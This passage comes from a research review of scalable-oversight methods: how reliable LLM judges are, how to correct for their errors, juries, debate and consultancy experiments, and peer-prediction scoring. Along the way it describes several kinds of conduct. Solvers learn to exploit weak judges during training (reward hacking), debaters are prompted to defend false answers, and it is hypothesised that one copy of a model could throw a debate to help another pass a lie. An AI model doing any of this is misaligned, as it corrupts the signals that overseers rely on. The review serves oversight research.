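| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

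Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people almost as often as the two best judges did, but on questions with a correct answer it was wrong about a third of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. All 21 judges agreed with human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, so that test barely distinguished them. The table also shows that low position bias does not guarantee validity. GPT-5.4-mini had much less position bias than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was right less often.

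These figures may understate what some of the judges can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several others to keep the conditions comparable. A judge that works through a proof before giving a verdict may do better than one that answers at once.

Norman and colleagues argue that plain percentages exaggerate agreement because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people is 84.9%, but its kappa is only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that rate would give a kappa of 0.77. A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that the percentage excludes comparisons people called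 ties, while kappa includes them. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but a low value here may mean that a judge handles ties badly rather than that its other verdicts are mostly luck.

A judge's agreement with human labels is also only as informative as the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored the fluency of each summary's sentences from 1 to 5. Later papers that used SummEval to test model judges gave them different scales and different definitions of fluency, or no definition. The judges also scored one summary at a time or compared two. The human and model scores might therefore measure different qualities even when they correlate. And when the agent knows more than the human rater, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the rater will get a higher agreement score than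 one that notices them.

### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached one of the most favourable conclusions. They began with 37 general-purpose models and five kinds of prompt. The models judged whether an answer contained, for example, harmful advice, personal information or something damaging to a brand, or whether it matched a reference answer. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall, the share of bad outputs it catches. Every combination of model and prompt in the final round was at least 95.5% consistent over five repeated runs at a temperature of 0.

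*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers attacked four openly available models with methods meant to make them produce harmful text, and people labelled thousands of the outputs. Four existing safety judges then classified the same outputs. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% that guessing would achieve.

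The results differ partly because the studies tested judges on different material. The attacks can produce garbled or evasive text unlike anything in a judge's training data. Most of Biskupski and Kleber's 534 items were simpler, and only 34 involved such an attack. Selection also widened the difference. The safety researchers asked people to label only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so their accuracy figures describe the difficult cases rather than everything an attack produces. Biskupski and Kleber instead dropped weak models and prompts after early rounds, and only 12 models reached the full test.

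The studies also used different judges. The safety study used older classifiers built for particular definitions of harm. Biskupski and Kleber tested one of these classifiers, Llama Guard 3, along with other specialised models. They found that the specialised models did worse on average than a small general-purpose model, so the two studies partly agree.

The reference labels are another source of disagreement. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, one person supplied the labels, so a high score means agreement with that person. In the safety study, an output counted as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that counted only usable instructions as harmful would be marked wrong on some of these cases.

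The safety study also illustrates how an attack can exploit a judge's errors by accident. One of its attack methods generates many outputs and keeps any that a judge flags as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless outputs. The attack then looks successful although the model produced nothing harmful. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark therefore does not carry over to outputs that someone has selected or optimised against its verdicts, so a designer has to measure its errors on the outputs it will check.

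### Correcting for a judge's errors

Once a designer knows a judge's error rates, they can estimate how many outputs are really bad. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad outputs, wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and flags 12% of all outputs. If θ is the true share of bad outputs, the flags consist of the bad outputs it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake:

0.12 = 0.80θ + 0.10(1 − θ)

Solving for θ with this formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 2.9%. The uncorrected 12% is about four times as high. The counts for 10,000 outputs show why.

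| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 229 | 57 | 286 |
| Good outputs | 971 | 8,743 | 9,714 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Only 229 of the 1,200 flags, or 19%, are right, because good outputs are so much more common that the 10% wrongly flagged far outnumber the 80% of bad outputs caught. Much better judges have the same problem. A judge that caught 96% of bad outputs and wrongly flagged 4% of good ones would have an F1 score of 0.96 on a balanced test like Biskupski and Kleber's, but if only 3% of outputs were bad, 57% of its flags would be wrong.

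The corrected estimate is very sensitive to how often the judge flags good outputs. If the judge in the example actually flags 8% of good outputs instead of 10%, the estimate rises from 2.9% to 5.6%, and if it flags 12%, the estimate falls to zero. Errors in the catch rate matter much less. A catch rate of 70% gives an estimate of 3.3%, and one of 90% gives 2.5%. When failures are rare, a designer should therefore put most of the effort into measuring how often the judge flags good outputs.

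The error rates usually come from a small sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for this situation. It has three unknowns: the share of bad outputs θ, the catch rate T and the wrong-flag rate F. An output that both a person and the judge have labelled can fall into four groups:

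- bad and flagged, with probability θT
- bad and not flagged, with probability θ(1 − T)
- good and flagged, with probability (1 − θ)F
- good and not flagged, with probability (1 − θ)(1 − F).

If only the judge has labelled an output, the probability of a flag is θT + (1 − θ)F. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the outputs, and it measures how well a choice of θ, T and F fits the data. The method searches in small steps for the values with the highest likelihood, keeping T and F within set bounds. If a step takes either one out of bounds, the method moves it to the nearest permitted value.

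The bounds can come from earlier experience with the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human labels. Suppose people label 103 outputs, of which 100 are good and 3 are bad, and the judge flags 10 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. Their procedure then puts F between about 7% and 14%, and T between about 35% and 84%. The bounds on T are wide because three bad outputs are too few to estimate precisely what share the judge catches. The bounds narrow as people label more outputs.

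The paper's formulas show how much it helps to know the error rates. Suppose the judge from the worked example labels 100 outputs for every one that a person labels. If the designer knew T and F exactly, the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much it changes by chance, would be about one-fourteenth of what it is with the human labels alone. If the designer had to estimate T and F from those same human labels without any bounds, the variance would fall by only about 13%, and adding more judge labels, however many, would not reduce it much further.

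Bounds are a compromise between these cases, but if they exclude the true error rates, they bias the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simpler case in which the designer fixes T and F at single values. In their experiments with toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with competing methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. These gains are useful but modest, and they depend on the judge making errors at the same rate in the labelled sample as in the rest, so labels from ordinary outputs cannot correct its verdicts on adversarial ones.

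Choosing carefully which outputs people label can also save effort. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its level in the whole collection. This took about a third fewer human labels than random selection to reach a given accuracy. The method estimates how well the judge agrees with people, so it still depends on reliable human labels.

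### Do juries help?

Another way to reduce errors is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With enough such judges, the majority would almost always be right.

Real judges tend to get the same items wrong. A standard model of this, the beta-binomial distribution, gives each item its own chance q of getting a correct vote. Judges vote independently on any one item, but q is high for easy items and low for difficult ones. If p is the average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the parameters are 0.7 and 0.3, and a majority of five is right about 72% of the time, a gain of two percentage points over a single judge, compared with 14 if the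 judges' errors were independent.

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less informative. With independent errors, all five judges would be wrong together on 0.2% of items, and a unanimous verdict would be right 98.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they are all wrong together on 10.6% of items, and a unanimous verdict is right only 81% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested this model by asking the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and combining the answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons in which the worse answer often looks better, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 70.0% for five judges that are each 70% accurate, so the extra votes add almost nothing. The beta-binomial predictions were within two percentage points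 of the observed accuracy for every such jury, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

Different models make less similar mistakes, but their errors are still substantially correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a labelling task. For k judges with average error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is 2.18 here. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so any number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Some of these items may have incorrect reference labels, which would make all nine judges look wrong even if they were right.

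*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. In one example, treating their 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as independent gave a statistically significant preference (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the judges' shared errors, so choosing judges from several companies is unlikely to remove them. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimous about a type of harmful request but disagreed with the human labels.

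A jury of models is most useful against errors that its members do not share, such as random variation or one model's preference for its own text. Disagreement within a jury can also help an overseer decide which cases to send to a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

Letting judges respond to one another may do more than voting, but the evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24 percentage points more than in their first round. But this was no better than GLM-5.1 alone, which scored 90.0%. The program also recorded unreadable first-round responses as verdicts for answer A, which may have understated the judges' first-round accuracy. When Biskupski and Kleber asked single models to review their own verdicts,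 nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse.

### Larger and newer judges

If juries help so little, a designer might do better to use a more capable judge. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of judgments. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models (1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and of the best judge on each set.

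| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading comparisons) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (general comparisons) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Larger models did clearly better on the misleading comparisons and somewhat better on users' preferences, but not on the other two tests. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On the tests that compare pairs of answers, no MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points from the one before, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

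Norman and colleagues found a different pattern in OpenAI's models, whose kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. Their kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, barely changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), so a designer who tested only that agreement would have missed the improvement.

More capable judges were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Reversing the order on LLMBar changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, with the newest release, M2.7, at the top of that range. Across the eight judges, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and how often a judge's verdict changed. Part of this correlation is built in, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order is reversed must be wrong in one of the two orders.

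Even a better judge can mislead someone who tracks an agent over time. Suppose 2.9% of the agent's outputs are bad, and the designer replaces the judge in the worked example with one that catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags only 5% of good ones. The share of flagged outputs falls from 12% to 7.4%, although the agent has not changed. The designer has to run both judges on the same outputs and measure the new judge's error rates to tell an improvement in the agent from the effect of changing judges.

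## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one by hearing arguments?

If the agent is the most capable model available, no stronger model can judge it. A weaker judge may miss an error that it would understand if someone pointed it out. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate to provide this help. A second model, as capable as the agent, looks for errors and explains them to the judge.

### How debate and consultancy work

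In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a typical version:

1. The experimenter takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and assigns one to each debater.
2. Each debater reasons privately and then writes an argument for its answer.
3. The debaters read each other's arguments and reply, for three rounds in all.
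4. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

Both debaters usually run on the same model, so neither is better at arguing. In some versions, such as the one in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judge can also question the debaters between rounds.

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for a single answer with no opponent, and the judge questions it for a few rounds before deciding. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, in which a person hears only from the model they are rating.

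The argument for debate is that a lie is less likely to win when an equally able opponent can expose it. Suppose a false answer would persuade the judge 70% of the time if nobody objected. If the opponent finds the flaw 90% of the time, and the judge recognises it in 80% of those cases, the lie succeeds only about 20% of the time (0.7 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)). A debater who wants to win then does better with the truth. But if the judge recognises the flaw in only 20% of those cases, the lie succeeds 57% of the time, and even an opponent who always found the flaw would only lower that to 56%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw to a human judge likewise helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

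The judge also has to reject invented objections, because a debater arguing against a true answer will look for flaws in it too. If the judge finds false objections as convincing as real ones, the honest debater has no advantage. So the judge does not need to be able to solve the problem, but does need to tell good criticism from bad. Even that may be too hard if a debater can build a persuasive argument that is too complicated for the judge to evaluate. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a variant called prover–estimator debate to reduce this risk.

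### What the 2024 experiments found

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer, and a program checked any passages they quoted from it. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was ability. These six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used images.

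Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since half of the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Debate had mixed results on the text questions when compared with a harder baseline, the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
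|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but even then every judge did better by reading the article itself. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did having the debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict tended to make it less accurate or change nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge then focused less on the stronger models' reasoning.

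In experiments where the agent chose its own side, as a deployed model would, a consultant that chose the wrong answer usually persuaded the judge anyway. In debate, the judge caught far more of these errors, though it also rejected somewhat more of the right answers. For training, accepting a wrong answer matters more than rejecting a right one, because rewarding a persuasive mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

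### The judge that believes everything

When the consultants chose for themselves, they picked the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one, so a judge that always believed them would have been right just as often. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use this to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always gives it a probability of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score well with a weak judge and a strong agent. But it involves no oversight, because the judge would still believe the agent if it began to lie.

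They propose measuring the agent's incentive instead. The agent score difference is how much more an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations.

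| Judge | p(true) | p(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the agent and favours the true answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Finds the false argument more convincing | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 |

The judge that believes everything scores zero, because an agent gains nothing by telling it the truth. When two copies of a model debate by writing at the same time, the judge reads the same exchange whichever side the agent is on. The two probabilities therefore add up to one, and the score difference measures much the same thing as accuracy. In consultancy, the two measures can give different results.

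Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and three stronger models as agents, some with a calculator. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which avoid infinite values. Under their formula, the difference is twice the gap between p(true) and p(false), so the example above would score 0.4.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier version) |
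|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answering alone | 1.24 |
| One written argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate performed best, but its lead over the unaided judge was modest, equivalent to raising the average probability for the true answer from about 0.81 to about 0.85. The test used 100 easy problems and one small judge, so it is weak evidence that debate would help elsewhere.

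The poor result for consultancy is more striking, because the judge would have given a better training signal by ignoring the consultant. A single written argument did far less harm, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions makes a judge easier to manipulate. But the consultant was also told that its arguments did not have to be correct, while the model writing a single argument was not, so the instructions may explain part of the gap.

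A protocol with a good average score can also reward lying on some questions. If p(true) is 0.9 and p(false) is 0.3 on nine questions out of ten, and the values are swapped on the tenth, the average difference between their natural logs is 0.88. That looks good, but training would still reward lies on questions like the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also reporting a protocol's worst scores, since one undetected piece of dangerous code could cause serious harm.

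### Debate between newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more capable models on harder problems, without assigning them sides to defend. One model, the proposer, attempts a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and argues for its solution. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant assigned to argue for a wrong answer, because the proposer chooses what to argue in both conditions.

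The gains below are in percentage points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the judge's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution instead of only summarising what others said about it.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
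| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

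This is a clearer success than in 2024, because nothing was hidden from the judges and three of the five pairs still gained substantially. In those three pairs, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points without noticeably raising its rejection rate for correct ones. But the size of the gain depends on the prompt, and with simpler instructions the Qwen3.5-122B pair gained only 7.3 points.

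Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the results can't show which condition matters more. Adding a critic also led the two weakest judges to do less checking of their own, so a designer who adds one could be wrong to assume that scrutiny has increased.

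Replies after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. For the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For checking finished answers, one independent critique therefore seems to give most of the benefit of a full debate and costs less to run.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked at how the outcome varies with ability. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

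chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives about a 91% chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models earned higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither rating changed much with capability.

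Engels and colleagues take this as a good sign because it suggests that more persuasive debaters do not overwhelm the judge. They also say that one would expect a flat line from an adversarial game, where a more capable liar faces a more capable opponent. The flat line gives no assurance about a capable liar facing a weaker critic. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were slightly more accurate with stronger debaters, mainly when the debaters had an article to quote from.

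Engels and colleagues estimate from their fitted lines that oversight by debate has a 51.7% chance of success when the overseen model is 400 points higher in general capability. The estimate allows for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. A 51.7% success rate would be more impressive over several steps, all of which must succeed, than over a single step, where it would be barely better than guessing between two answers. In either case, it would be far too low for a safety-critical decision.

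### People as judges

Most of these experiments use models in place of human judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 631 debate speeches. Fifteen people had rated each one from 1 to 5 as an opening speech. The strongest of the 23 model judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by older programs. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. For speeches by human experts, its average was close to the human raters' average of about 4.

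In a debate, the judge only has to choose between two sides, so its general harshness would matter less than in a system that rewards each answer by its absolute score. But the raters assessed how good a speech was, not whether its conclusion was true. Selected model judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. A model that can write a better speech than an expert might also be able to do so when arguing for the wrong side.

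Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people and models the same kind of debate after measuring what they already believed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether mirror life, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules, raises safety concerns. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

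The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin flip, and the final nine-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Confident judgments were more accurate, however. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with people who went on to discuss their debate together, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. An overseer could use confidence to decide which cases need another look, although only 28% of judgments were that confident.

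Model judges mostly started from a much higher level.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma's result is worrying because hearing both sides lowered the small model's accuracy from almost three-quarters to about chance. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so their results provide little evidence about how a judge performs on questions it can't answer alone.

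Carro and colleagues therefore also told models to hold a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. This setup is a poor imitation of a mistaken person, because a model that keeps a belief given in its prompt may just be following instructions.

People are not a reliable standard either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In another experiment, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident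 in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

A person who always agreed with the model would have been right 75% of the time, so a protocol has to do better than simple deference before its human judge adds anything. Recchia and colleagues reexamined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Perhaps participants mostly relied on what they already knew and trusted the model on the rest, a strategy that would stop working once the model knew everything they did. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which could explain the lower accuracy.

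### Models that lie because someone told them to

Most of the evidence on debate is limited because the dishonest debaters are models prompted to defend a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this, and their measure depends on such prompting, since p(false) has to come from an agent that argues for the false answer. Developers train these models to be honest, which may make them unconvincing liars. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters to keep to a consistent line because they feared that the two sides would otherwise drift towards the same truthful position. A model that had learned to deceive might defend false answers more convincingly, so the experiments probably overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth.

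A model told to lie also defends whichever false answer the experimenter picks. A model with its own reason to deceive could lie only on questions where the judge is weak, and the average over all questions would then be a poor guide to how often its lies succeed. The same doubt applies to a reassuring result in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a model acting as verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that another model was told to defend.

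Elasky and colleagues had every proposer argue for its own solution, so none was prompted to lie. But the wrong solutions were honest mistakes, and the proposers had not been trained to hide them.

Training is a better test because a model can learn to mislead the judge without anyone telling it to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. One copy of the model wrote a solution and, in the debate condition, another copy wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

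Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors. Its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less closely. With a critic, the verdicts remained informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The added stability matters more than the two-point gain because, where nobody knows the correct answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

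The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured long text. Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in their debate training, where the solver improved but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to Wells and colleagues' easier problems and restricted reasoning, but Kenton and colleagues' early runs suggest that the balance between the players is at least as important. The word limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

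The solver learned to exploit an even weaker judge more quickly, but letting the solver answer the critique offset this. Replies may therefore help more in training than they did when Elasky and colleagues used debate only to check finished answers. Kenton and colleagues also began some runs with a prompt that told the model to misbehave, and training still raised its accuracy, more so with debate than without. A reward can thus override an instruction to misbehave, but it is much less certain whether it would override a goal that the model had acquired earlier and kept hidden.

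Debate also relies on the two sides remaining opponents. In Kenton and colleagues' training, any votes one player gained came from the other, so two players each maximizing only its own reward could not both gain from an agreement. But both players were copies of the same model. If that model had a goal outside the game that required the judge to accept a particular false answer, the critic could lose on purpose by raising a weak objection and not mentioning the real flaw.

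## Can models be rewarded for truth when no judge knows the answer?

Debate still needs a judge who recognises a real flaw when someone points it out. Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right, because it scores each answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward people for honest feedback that nobody could check. Their rule required the designer to know in advance how one person's opinion relates to another's, which designers rarely know. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gets this relationship from a language model, which can estimate how probable one text is given another.

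### How the scoring works

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models that answer questions. Several participants answer the same question. In each round one of them is the source, another is the target, and a separate model is the expert. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it. The source earns the difference between the two logarithms:

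source's score = ln Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.4 beforehand.

| Source's answer | Expert's probability afterwards | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and informative | 0.7 | +0.56 |
| Empty | 0.4 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.25 | −0.47 |

The expert earns the sum of the two logarithms. This is the log score applied to each forecast, so the expert does best by reporting its actual probabilities. The target earns nothing in that round, but the roles rotate, and a participant does not know which role its answer will be used for.

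In the experiments, the expert read three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers to each, and then the new question. The researchers calculated the probability that the expert assigned to the full text of the target's answer. The expert never had to judge whether an answer was right. Most of the answers' text was reasoning, so the reasoning accounted for most of the score.

### What the theorems guarantee

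Subtracting the second logarithm fixes a weakness of rewarding agreement alone. In the earlier example, two models that each judge 80% of proofs correctly get a point whenever their verdicts match, so they score highest by approving everything. Peer prediction gives them no reward for this, because an expert that already expects approval predicts no better after seeing the source's verdict.

| What the two models do | Source's average score |
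|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.066 |
| The source reverses its verdicts and the target is honest | −0.205 |
| Both approve every proof | 0 |
| Both reverse their verdicts | 0.066 |

The expert expects honest reports in the second row, while in the other rows it has learned how the two models behave. If both models reverse their verdicts, "wrong" comes to mean "correct", and one verdict predicts the other just as well as before.

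Qiu and colleagues' first theorem covers any number of participants and experts who share a prior, meaning that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. The proof uses the fact that the honest source's average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer without learning anything new can't increase it. The theorem does not ensure that participants will settle on honesty, because another equilibrium can give the same expected payoff, as the last row of the table shows.

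The theorem also defines honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. Rewarding honesty therefore rewards truth only if the participants' private answers tend to be right, or at least go wrong in different ways.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, so the second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as the participants' and experts' priors come from the same population and don't differ too widely. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. A participant can gain only a little by misreporting, because a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

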